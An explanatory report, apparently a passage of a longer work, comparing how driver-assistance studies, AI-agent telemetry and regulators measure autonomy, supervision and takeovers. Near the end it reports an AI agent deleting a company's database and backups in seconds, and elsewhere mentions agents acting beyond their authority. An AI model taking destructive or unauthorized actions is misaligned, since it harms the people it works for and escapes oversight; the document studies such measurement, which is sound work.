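In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cars with cameras and data loggers and ask people to drive as they normally would, with no researcher in the car and no set route. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the largest and reports data from 122 drivers and 511,638 miles. Some drivers had the equipment in their own cars for over a year, and others borrowed a car from MIT for a month. Cameras filmed the driver's face, the cabin and the road ahead, while loggers recorded the car's position, its movements and the state of its systems. The researchers also asked drivers in questionnaires and interviews what they thought the car could do.

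A coding agent's log starts when somebody opens the agent, whereas a car's logger also records trips on which the driver never turned assistance on. The car's cameras record where the driver was looking and what the traffic was doing.

*Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, followed 2,642 Cadillacs over 14 months and 24 million miles, using data the cars sent to General Motors. If a driver ignores repeated requests to take over, Super Cruise eventually stops the car in its lane. This happened six times. The drivers may have been asleep, tried to steer without the system detecting it, or been testing what it would do. The data could not show which, but a camera in the cabin probably would have.

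### Tesla drivers in the MIT study

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a paper from the MIT project, reports that drivers used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. They drove 323,384 miles in total, according to Slashdot's news summary *MIT Study*, so they used Autopilot for about 112,500 miles.

The researchers examined 18,928 disengagements, the moments when Autopilot switched off, or one for every six Autopilot miles. In 8,729 of these (46%), they found a "tricky situation", a challenge on the road that the driver had to handle, and they judged that the driver responded in time in every case. Slashdot gives a total of 8,682 tricky situations and reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of cases and reacted quickly in 4.5%, with the remaining 4.9% classed as "other". The researchers concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they noticed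 what mattered and took over when needed.

The analysis started from disengagements, so it would not have included a case where a driver read messages for ten seconds and Autopilot drove on without trouble. The result provides good evidence that drivers who took over did so in time, but little evidence about how closely they watched the road between takeovers.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* raises a second problem, the choice of drivers. The project recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where many members are fans of the company or own its shares. It checked the criminal and driving records of people who borrowed cars, and gave them more training than a buyer normally gets. The writer discloses a history of disputes with Fridman, but the point about recruitment does not depend on his word. The researchers also warned that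 their drivers were unusually interested in technology, that the sample had no teenagers, and that attention might slip over a longer period.

A later MIT analysis compared drivers' glances near the time of 290 driver-initiated disengagements and found that drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on, according to the news site InsideEVs. This is compatible with the earlier result, because drivers may look away more on quiet stretches and look back as a problem builds up. That would work well for slowing traffic but badly for hazards that appear without warning.

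### Attention over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, worked with MIT to test whether attention changes with experience. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo S90s to 29 people for four weeks each and analysed 138.8 hours of driving on motorways and similar roads. Trained analysts coded the video for tasks that occupy the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or using the car's screen. The drivers took part in three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. Each cell in the table shows results for the first two weeks, then the last two.

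| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist on | Time distracted with Pilot Assist | Time distracted without assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |

Groups A and B were more than three times as distracted while using Pilot Assist in the second two weeks as in the first two. But group B used it for only about 36 minutes in the second period and was distracted for 24.7% of that time, or about nine minutes shared among ten people. Nearly all of that was eating, grooming or handling objects, and a few long meals while driving could account for it. IIHS's earlier announcement, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, reported that drivers were more than twice as likely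 to lose focus after a month with Pilot Assist, based on an earlier version of group A's data.

The evidence from group C is firmer because it covers almost 26 hours of driving with Pilot Assist. From the start, drivers in this group were distracted for about a third of that time, roughly twice the share when they drove unassisted, although the difference was statistically significant only in the first two weeks. They covered more miles than groups A and B, had the newest software, and received training that stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits, so the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

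The drivers as a whole used Pilot Assist less as the weeks went on, from about 28% of driving time down to 16%. Someone who saw only the usage log might have concluded that the drivers were becoming more cautious.

The second IIHS study, with MIT, suggests that drivers learn how much inattention a system will allow. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people new to assisted driving who had a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a silent message, then added sounds, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, drivers received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles.

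Silent alerts rose from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while alerts that escalated beyond the silent stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road, but responded sooner when a silent alert appeared. IIHS president David Harkey, quoted in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), said the drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

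Alert counts can both understate and overstate inattention. Serious alerts fell even though the video shows that attention got worse. In 52% of the silent alerts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, because the sensor detects turning force rather than touch. Darkness and sunglasses hid the driver's gaze in about a third of the silent alerts and in 11 of the 16 lockouts, so the video is least complete for the worst lapses. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

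*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a larger study for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, found no such effect. In the study, 120 drivers each borrowed one of ten cars with driver assistance for four weeks. They drove 216,585 miles, 32% of them with both steering and speed assistance on. They did other things at the wheel, but this was not related to whether the assistance was on. The IIHS trials also lasted about a month, so the length of exposure does not explain the different results. Differences in the assistance systems, or in the tasks each team counted as distracting, may explain them. Chance could also play a part, since each IIHS group had only nine to 14 drivers.

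### Who starts a disengagement

The simplest measure of how long a system drives alone is the time between switching it on and off. For Super Cruise, the median was 2.6 minutes and the mean 5.1. American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021) reports that drivers in an MIT study of the same system took control far more often than the researchers had anticipated. Pnina Gershon, who led the study, had expected drivers to leave it on until their exit.

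In LeBlanc and colleagues' study, when drivers used Super Cruise more than once on a trip, the median gap before they turned it back on was 49 seconds, so a short engagement does not mean that the driver gave up on the system. The measured length of an engagement also depends on what counts as ending it. In 57% of engagements, the driver steered at least once, for example to change lanes, and Super Cruise stopped steering briefly and then resumed. Counting each of these interruptions as a disengagement would make the typical engagement look much shorter.

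Studies usually separate disengagements that the driver starts from those that the system starts, but a log can blur the two. Super Cruise asked drivers to take the wheel once every 8.8 minutes on average. LeBlanc and colleagues sorted 137,548 of these requests by cause:

| Cause of the request | Share |
|---|---|
| the system reached a limit, such as missing lane markings or the end of the mapped road | 58% |
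| the driver had not responded to a reminder to watch the road | 24% |
| the driver was already steering, for example onto an exit | 12% |
| the driver had switched the system off, for example by braking, without taking the wheel | 4% |
| a fault | 2% |

In at least 16% of cases, the driver had already begun to take over when the system issued the request. Another 24% of requests responded to the driver's apparent inattention rather than to the system reaching its limits.

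In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, each with video and sensor data from the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after the system disengaged. They then removed unclear cases and takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. Many takeovers are therefore planned, and a raw count of disengagements would overstate how often something had gone wrong. In 65.6% of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, so a log that recorded only the disengagement would put the start of those takeovers too late.

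Wang and Zhou also measured time to collision, the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A driver 30 metres behind a car and gaining on it by 5 metres per second has six seconds. In 2,031 takeovers the gap was still closing at disengagement, and in 78.5% of these the shortest time to collision came in the five seconds after disengagement rather than the five before. The danger therefore often peaks after the system has stopped driving. Some of this is unavoidable because a car takes time to slow down, so it does not show that drivers acted too late.

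The clips come from a recorder built on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and enthusiasts contributed many of them from their own drives. The camera faced the road, so the study cannot show where drivers were looking. The study also kept only the moments around takeovers, so it cannot show how much of their driving they handed to the system.

### Share of all miles and share of available miles

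LeBlanc and colleagues' data give three answers to the question of how much people used Super Cruise. It was on for 7% of all miles, 18% of motorway miles, and 45% of the miles on which the conditions for using it were met. Scaled to a driver who covers 1,000 miles, the figures are roughly these:

| Miles | Number | Share with Super Cruise on (72 miles) |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 1,000 | 7% |
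| On motorways | 400 | 18% |
| Where Super Cruise was available | 160 | 45% |

The share of all miles shows how much driving the system does, which matters for estimating how many crashes it could cause or prevent, while the share of available miles shows how willing people are to use it when they can. The two can move in opposite directions when a carmaker makes the system available in more places. Suppose it extends the system to city streets, and a driver uses it for 20 of the 200 miles this adds. The share of all miles rises from 7.2% to 9.2% and the share of available miles falls from 45% to 26%, so a headline could accurately report either a rise or a fall in use.

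Whether a system counts as "available" can also depend on the driver's own choices. The conditions for Super Cruise included having adaptive cruise control enabled and the car centred in its lane. A driver who never enables cruise control contributes no available miles, so 45% probably overstates how often people accept the system when the road allows it.

Use also depends on driving conditions. The odds that a driver would turn on Super Cruise during a stretch of motorway were about 2.6 times as high in free-flowing traffic as when traffic was slow throughout, and they were lower in rain and in cities. The system therefore did a disproportionate share of the easy driving. Comparing its safety record with that of unassisted driving would make it look safer than it is unless the conditions were matched.

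Instructions also make a large difference. For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) advised drivers to use assistance on interstate motorways whenever they thought it safe. The drivers used it over 70% of the time, about four times the Super Cruise share of motorway miles, though the cars also differed. The 70% is better evidence of how much driving people can hand over than of how much they choose to. The system's warnings became more frequent with prolonged use, as did the silent alerts in the IIHS study.

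### Rare crashes and missing drivers

Naturalistic studies are far too small to measure how often serious crashes happen. None of LeBlanc and colleagues' 2,642 cars sent an automatic crash notification from a road where Super Cruise worked, but after 1.7 million miles of Super Cruise driving, the true rate could be as high as about one per 570,000 miles. The MIT study had covered fewer than 570,000 miles by 2017. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as hard braking, or official crash reports, which cover more driving but rarely show what the driver was doing beforehand.

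These studies also miss everyone who refuses to have a camera in the car, and those people may drive differently. Volunteers may behave better because they know someone will watch the video, but Reagan and colleagues recorded one participant steering with a leg at over 55 mph, for more than 20 seconds at a time, with no steering assistance on.

Carmakers could use their telemetry to check how unusual the volunteers are, because it also covers customers who would never agree to be filmed. If filmed drivers of one model turned assistance on about as often as its other owners and received about as many attention alerts per mile, it would be more reasonable to assume that the other owners also looked away from the road about as much as the filmed drivers did.

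## Why figures from different products are hard to compare

Software agents have no shared unit for measuring use. Each company chooses its own unit, way of measuring time and group of users, and changing just one of these can double or halve the result. Studies of driver assistance, by contrast, can all report use as a share of miles, even when they count different miles.

### Clocks and parallel work

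Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes, waits 40 minutes for its user to answer a permission request, and works for another 20. The run lasts 80 minutes by elapsed time, but 40 under the rule that Johnston and colleagues apply to Codex, which drops gaps of more than 30 minutes between responses. If the user had answered after 25 minutes, the rule would have kept the gap and given 65 minutes, so a faster answer can make a run look longer.

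Under Anthropic's rule, the same work would count as two 20-minute turns if the agent had stopped to ask which database to use. The rule is unclear about permission requests, so the original example could count as 40 minutes or 80. The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas* would probably count it as 80, because it measures time up to the agent's last output before the user's next message, and people usually approve an action with a click, not a message.

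If the user switches on auto-approve, the agent does the same work without waiting for approval, and the elapsed time falls from 80 minutes to 40. Its measured run length halves even though it is working more independently.

Using one cut-off for every product would not fully solve the problem, because their users reply at different speeds. SyFI found that 79.6% of waits for a Claude user's next message ended within five minutes, compared with 69.8% for Codex. If people answer permission requests about as quickly as they send their next message, a five-minute cut-off would count a larger share of those waits as agent work in Claude's logs than in Codex's.

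When agents run in parallel, the figure also depends on who starts them. If an agent starts four subagents that each work for 15 minutes at the same time, a turn clock records a single 15-minute stretch. If the user had started the four jobs in separate threads, the same clock would record four 15-minute turns, and OpenAI's daily total would record an hour. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent started at least one subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions.

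### Units, users and tasks

If one unsupervised agent makes 200 tool calls and 100 supervised agents make two each, half of the calls are unsupervised, but only about 1% of the agents are. Both figures are correct, but the share of calls measures how much activity goes unwatched, while the share of agents reflects how people usually set up their agents.

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample. If software tasks each took five times as many calls as other tasks, software would make up only about 17% of tasks.

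Averaging over people and pooling their work can also give very different figures. In Johnston and colleagues' data, the average engineer on an organisational account produced 26.8% of their output tokens in Codex rather than ChatGPT. Codex's share of all these engineers' tokens combined is 88.3%, because the engineers who use Codex generate far more text than those who don't. For legal staff, the two figures are 1.9% and 17.6%. An article could use either the average or the pooled share to describe how far a profession has moved to agents.

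A growing product can also appear to lose autonomy while every group of its users gives the agent more. Suppose experienced users' turns lengthen from 4 minutes to 5, and new users' turns from 1 minute to 1.25:

| | Experienced users | New users | Average turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 turns of 4 minutes | 1,000 turns of 1 minute | 2.5 minutes |
| After | 1,000 turns of 5 minutes | 4,000 turns of 1.25 minutes | 2 minutes |

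Turns are 25% longer in both groups, but the average turn is 20% shorter because new users now account for four turns in five. With the original mix of users, the average would be 3.1 minutes.

Differences in tasks can reverse a comparison between two products. Suppose 80% of requests to product A are quick questions, which take one minute each, and the rest are building jobs, which take 20. Its average run is 4.8 minutes. Product B takes 0.8 minutes for a question and 16 for a building job, but half of its requests are building jobs, so its average run is 8.4 minutes. B has the longer average even though it has shorter runs for both kinds of work.

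### Defaults and the human in the loop

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This mode uses automatic checks instead of approval requests. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans.

This change makes approval figures from before and after August hard to compare. Suppose 30 of every 100 users turn automatic approval on, 10 always want to approve by hand, and 60 keep the default. Making automatic approval the default then raises the share of users on it from 30% to 90%. An analyst must also decide whether auto mode counts as auto-approve, since its checks can block an action.

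Measuring human involvement also requires deciding what counts. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" who supervises an agent to be another AI system, so an automated check could count as supervision in their scheme but not under a definition that requires a person.

Even when a person is present, the measured level of human involvement depends on which activities count. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes checking an agent's work afterwards from monitoring it live. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and its user approves five, watches another 35 as they happen, and reads the final result. Human involvement is 5% if only approvals count, 40% if watching also counts, and 100% if the final check is taken to cover every action. Software logs usually record only the approvals.

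Customer-service containment rates use yet another definition of human involvement, which counts employees but not the customers being served. Anthropic's classifier could label the same exchange as having a human in the loop because the customer was giving instructions. The same conversations could therefore give an AI support agent a score of 100% on both containment and human involvement.

### Classifiers and percentiles

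Two vendors with identical usage can report different delegation rates if their classifiers make different errors. If 30% of conversations are truly delegated, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others produces a figure of 32%. One that catches 80% and wrongly flags 20% produces 38%. Readers could easily mistake this six-point gap for a difference between the vendors' customers.

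Classifiers also use different categories. Baumann and colleagues label each prompt with one of eight purposes, including debugging, testing and saving work to version control. Johnston and colleagues use categories such as "engineering operations" and "code validation". Debugging might fall under several of these, so converting one set of results into the other would require relabelling the original messages, but OpenAI's messages are private.

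Estimates of how long tasks would take a person differ in what they include. OpenAI's method, described by Johnston and colleagues, counts whatever the user requested. The judge in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) counts only successful output, leaving out failed tasks, abandoned requests and time spent setting up agents. If a user asks for an eight-hour job, gives up on it and gets a one-hour job done instead, OpenAI's method records a request for an eight-hour task, while METR's records one hour of work.

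"Agent" has no fixed meaning. Johnston and colleagues treat Codex as agentic and ChatGPT as conversational, but acknowledge that the distinction is not absolute. In one week of June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool, and about 40% of Codex turns did not. Classifying turns by tool use instead of product would therefore move many ChatGPT turns into the agentic category and many Codex turns out of it.

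Zed's *Agent Metrics* (2026) shows that agents can rank very differently by turn time depending on the percentile used. Zed makes a code editor in which people can run agents from many companies, and it publishes turn times for each. In the copy of 22 June, Cursor's turns were the second longest of ten agents at the 10th percentile (12.3 seconds), in the middle at the median, and the shortest at the 90th percentile (253.7 seconds).

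Zed also interprets turn length differently from Anthropic. It ranks agents by speed, so it treats a short turn as good. In Zed's November update, GitHub Copilot had the fastest median turn of Zed's ten most-used agents, at 33.9 seconds, down from 41.4 in June. Someone who treats turn length as a sign of autonomy would conclude that Copilot had become less independent, though it may just have become faster.

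### Published figures side by side

| Source | Figure | Unit | Population | Period | What stops the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | median about 45 seconds | turn | all interactive Claude Code users | to February 2026 | the agent finishes or asks, or the user interrupts |
| Jellyfish Research | median 1 minute | turn | customers' Claude Code users | spring 2026 | the user's next input; idle gaps count |
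| Zhu and colleagues | median 38 seconds | request | 43 Claude Code and Codex users | to June 2026 | the agent's last output before the next message |
| Zed | median 63 seconds (Claude), 55 seconds (Codex) | turn | Zed users who share data | month to 22 June 2026 | the response is complete |
| Johnston and colleagues | median 2.5 hours | one person's day | OpenAI employees using Codex | 11 June 2026 | a gap of more than 30 minutes |
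| Anthropic | interruptions: 5% to 9% | turn | Claude Code users who joined after 19 September 2025 | to February 2026 | – |
| Baumann and colleagues | interruptions: 4.5% | turn | open-source developers who publish their sessions | to September 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | human involved: 73% | tool call | public API customers | late 2025 to early 2026 | – |
| Intercom | resolved: 67% | customer contact | over 7,000 teams | 2026 | – |

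The two medians from Zed are the best pair to compare, because both were timed the same way, in the same editor and the same month. Claude's median turn was 16% longer than Codex's. But people choose which agent to use for which job, and Zed cannot see which model an outside agent runs or what subscription the user has. The comparison describes how Zed users who opted into data collection used the two agents, which may differ from how the agents would perform on the same work.

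Anthropic's interruption rate can reasonably be compared with Baumann and colleagues' rate, since both count interrupted turns and most of the second dataset comes from Claude Code. The medians of 45 and 38 seconds were timed in similar ways but come from very different groups of users, so the seven-second gap means little.

The 2.5 hours for OpenAI's employees is a day's total, while the 45 seconds for Claude Code's users is the length of a single turn, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's employees give agents 200 times as much autonomy. The 73% and the 67% aren't comparable either, because a higher value means more human involvement in the first and less employee involvement in the second.

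### What a common measure would need

Companies don't have to agree on one way of timing agents if they record the same events. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for AI agents that give common names to events such as starting an agent or running a tool. If every product logged when each permission request appeared and when someone answered it, an analyst could calculate both the 80-minute and the 40-minute figures from the same log.

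A shared format also has to record the right facts. The telemetry that Jellyfish Research uses follows OpenTelemetry, yet it has no field for how a run was launched, and Jellyfish cannot tell a user who interrupts a run from one who adds information. To measure autonomy, a log would need to record at least:

- whether a person, a script or another agent started the run;
- who or what answered each permission request;
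- whether a person wrote each message that appears to come from the user;
- which agent started each subagent;
- why the turn ended.

Outside tools can already collect records from several vendors. Entire.io, the logger used for SWE-chat, supports eight agents, and Zed connects many of its agents through an open standard called the Agent Client Protocol. But both tools depend on the data each agent exposes. Entire.io can save a subagent's transcript only if the agent supports it, and Zed doesn't reliably receive the model name from outside agents.

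Publishing the calculation matters as much as the format. The University of Washington has released the code for its clock along with its logs, so others can change the rule and see how the results differ. The code also handles awkward cases, such as resumed sessions that contain old user messages. It starts the clock at the latest message before the model responds, whereas a simpler rule might start it hours too early.

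If vendors used the same fixed task categories, analysts could reweight two products' results to the same mix of tasks before comparing them. In the invented example above, reweighting product B to product A's mix cuts B's average from 8.4 minutes to 3.8, below A's 4.8. Vendors would need to check their classifiers on the same public transcripts, because otherwise they could sort the same task into different categories.

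Reporting figures by user experience would address the problem of growing user bases if companies measured experience the same way. Anthropic measures it by number of sessions in its study of Claude Code, but by time since sign-up in its Economic Index. Someone who signed up a year ago and has had ten sessions would be new by the first measure and experienced by the second.

### Proposals and their critics

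*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) begins by noting that there is no standard definition of an agent or standard collection of evaluation methods. Its online Agent Compendium sorts existing methods under five properties of agents, including autonomy. Shared names would help with comparison, but many of the methods reviewed are tests, such as navigating to a goal in an unfamiliar environment, and don't measure how much independence users give an agent.

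In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring the code that controls an agent for its potential impact and the oversight it allows, without running the agent. They demonstrate this on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. An assessor could apply the same scoring scheme to many products without seeing anyone's conversations. But every turn in the shop developer's session would get the same score, so the method is better suited to comparing what products allow than what people do with them.

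Johnston and colleagues suggest that future studies track the complexity of delegated tasks, running time, reuse of workflows, the number of agents running at once and what they produce. OpenAI can already measure much of this, but the list doesn't include supervision, so two companies could have the same figures regardless of how much of the agents' work their employees checked.

The *Agent Autonomy Score* from VirtusLab, a software consultancy, does count intervention. It is the share of tasks that an agent takes from assignment to merge with no clarifying questions, corrections or manual fixes, and VirtusLab recommends breaking it down by type of task. However, asking a question lowers an agent's score. An agent that asks a question in 20 of 100 tasks and completes all 100 correctly scores 80%. An agent that never asks, guesses wrongly in those 20 and has five of its mistakes caught before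 merging scores 95%. VirtusLab partly guards against this by requiring teams to track how reliable their tests are and to record flawed runs separately, but a wrong guess that nobody noticed would still score better than a question.

Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, object to run length for a different reason. One argues that an agent that works for 45 minutes by making calls it had no authority to make is more dangerous, not more autonomous. The commenter would instead measure how much an agent can accomplish within explicit permission boundaries. That measure would be a useful addition to any shared log, but it depends on users setting the boundaries in advance. The shop's developer never told her agent to leave the invoice templates alone, so its edits to them would have counted as work within its permissions.

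## Public reporting of autonomy statistics

A shared log format helps outsiders only if companies publish the data it records, and AI companies decide for themselves what to publish. For more than a decade, by contrast, regulators have required makers of self-driving cars to report on how independently their cars drive, so those reports show how such statistics work in practice.

### California's disengagement reports

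Until 2026, any company testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year how often the cars stopped driving themselves, events known as disengagements. A marked-up draft of the replacement rules, published by California DMV (2026), shows the old wording. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take control at once. Companies also had to report the cause in plain language, the type of road, who or what started the disengagement, and the miles each car drove itself every month.

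Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot fell outside the rule.

News outlets divided each company's miles by its reported disengagements and ranked the companies. But each company decided for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety. Suppose two companies with identical cars each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's test drivers take control 400 times. The first company reports all 400, or one every 250 miles. The second replays each takeover in a simulator, concludes that 10 would have ended in a collision, and reports only those, or one every 10,000 miles, which makes its cars look 40 times better.

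Apple's reported distance between disengagements made a similar jump within a single report, from about a mile or less to about 2,000 miles. The jump came when the company switched in mid-2018 from counting every takeover to counting only those it considered important.

The rankings also did not account for where the cars drove, so a company could improve its position by testing on quiet roads. A test driver who knows that each takeover will count against her employer also has a reason to delay taking over, which could make testing less safe.

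In 2025 the California DMV proposed to count every takeover the test driver thought appropriate, with monthly reports, map coordinates and a cause chosen from a fixed list. This would have removed most of the room for interpretation. The industry opposed the proposal, and the DMV dropped disengagement reports altogether. The DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. That criticism fits the 2025 proposal better than the old definition, which covered only failures and takeovers required for safety.

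Under the replacement, companies report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The January 2026 draft requires monthly reports, which must include failures even if a simulation predicts that they would have been harmless. The rules the state adopted in April also require data on hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

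The new measure is probably better for judging safety but worse for judging autonomy. If a test driver takes control because she doesn't trust the car's approach to a crowded crossing, and nothing has malfunctioned, the takeover isn't counted, even though it shows how much she was willing to let the car do on its own. A rule like California's also wouldn't count the shop developer's interruption, because her agent was working normally.

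### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA, the federal regulator, counts crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving under some conditions, and Level 2 assistance. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash within five days if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash and someone was killed or sent to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car was struck.

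The 30-second window stops a company from blaming the driver for a crash that began while the system was in control. In Wang and Zhou's takeover clips, the danger often peaked after the system had disengaged, which suggests that a long window is sensible. But a long window also includes some crashes unrelated to the system, such as one that happens 25 seconds after the driver switched it off to park.

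The 2025 version, in force since June of that year, relaxed several duties. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the five-day deadline replaced a one-day deadline. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that companies no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported. These two changes lose little information, but a third loses much more. If the only consequence of a crash is that a vehicle needs a tow, companies now have to report it only if an automated driving system was involved. Counts of Level 2 crashes from before and after June 2025 are therefore not comparable.

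The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles the systems drove, so its data alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. A company with ten times as many cars on the road will tend to report ten times as many crashes. Companies must report the crashes they learn about, so one whose cars automatically send back crash data will probably report more than one that waits for customers to complain. NHTSA also found that companies had sometimes recorded Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

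Most of each report is public. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the system's version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions the company designed the system for. The third matters most for studying autonomy because it shows whether the driver had given the system more control than it could handle.

### Tesla's quarterly figures

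Tesla has voluntarily published crash figures for years. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it, and one per 702,000 miles for US drivers overall.

Tesla chose to compare crash rates with and without Autopilot, which favours Autopilot because people use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose that Autopilot has no effect on safety, and that every car crashes 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and 1.5 times elsewhere. If 95% of Autopilot miles are on motorways, the rate with Autopilot is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1.5, or about 0.27 per million miles. If only 20% of other miles are on motorways, the rate without it is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.24. Autopilot then looks almost five times as safe even though it makes no difference. The gap in Tesla's figures is 6.4-fold,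 and without a breakdown by road type nobody outside the company can tell how much of it is due to Autopilot.

Tesla also counts a crash against Autopilot only if the system was active in the five seconds before impact. A crash ten seconds after the driver took over would count in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's. Tesla's figures don't include how often drivers had to take over.

### What AI developers publish

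AI developers, like Tesla, choose what to measure, when to publish and what to compare the results with. Anthropic acknowledges that its data on agents' autonomy "exists because we chose to build the infrastructure to collect it". Its February 2026 study mostly concerned turn length, approvals and interruptions, while the June study's main figures were actions per prompt and how decisions were divided. Both studies were informative, but they don't form a series. OpenAI likewise published its figures on Codex in a research paper, without promising a follow-up.

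Companies also use the word "interruption" for different things. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode lead to at least one interruption, by which it means that its product stopped to ask the user something. Anthropic found that users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, by which it means that the user stopped the agent. A rise in Cursor's figure would therefore mean that the agent was consulting people more, while a rise in Anthropic's would mean that people were stepping in more.

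The most useful figures missing from public reports are those that could embarrass a vendor, such as how often people interrupt sessions on auto-approve, how often they undo an agent's work, and how quickly they click through permission requests. Vendors may have innocent reasons for leaving these out, but a company that publishes voluntarily can also stop when the figures become unfavorable.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents and draws on public information and correspondence with developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had an agent-specific system card, a document describing a system's abilities and risks. The index rates autonomy by what a product's design allows, so even a complete entry would not show how much autonomy users give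 the agent.

### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws in the table requires a company to publish figures on run length, intervention or unsupervised use.

| Law | Closest requirement | Figures on autonomy in use? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | automatic logs, and a design that lets people oversee and stop the system | no |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | risk assessment, monitoring after release, reports of serious incidents | no |
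| California's SB 53 | a published safety framework, a report on each new model, reports of critical incidents | no |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | a published safety framework, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | no |

The EU's logging duty comes closest to covering the data needed for autonomy statistics. Once it applies, a company using a high-risk system, for example to screen job applicants, will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Regulators will be able to ask for the logs, but the company won't have to calculate or publish anything from them. Most coding agents are unlikely to count as high-risk.

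SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law does not define "meaningful", so each developer has to decide whether an engineer who glanced at a summary of the model's work was supervising it. Large developers must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in internal use of their models, where much of the most autonomous work takes place. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

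An incident report under California's SB 53 must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. NHTSA's crash report form shows whether an automated system was in control during the 30 seconds before a crash, but California's report has no equivalent item for AI.

### What incident databases leave out

Public databases of AI failures have the same gap. Wang, Zhu and colleagues worked with the two largest, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which collect press reports of harm and controversy. Their paper, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (November 2026), reports that neither records how autonomously an agent was running, how many actions it had taken since the last human input, whether anyone had to approve the harmful step, whether the harm was reversible, or who bore it.

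An AI agent deleted the database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. The speed is on record because it was newsworthy. A researcher who wanted to know how often such failures follow a long unsupervised run would have to reconstruct each case from press reports.

The researchers classified 453 of 695 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and the other 242 as high autonomy. Two coders agreed closely on the classification in a sample of 139 incidents (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the distinction is coarse. An agent counts as high autonomy whether its user approved a detailed plan or saw only a summary afterwards, although the user who approved the plan could have prevented the harm.

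According to this field, 54 of the 60 incidents in which people could see the problem but had no time to stop it involved high autonomy, compared with five of the 54 in which people came to depend on the AI in an unhealthy way. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common each failure is, since the databases contain only incidents that journalists noticed.

The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant ones.

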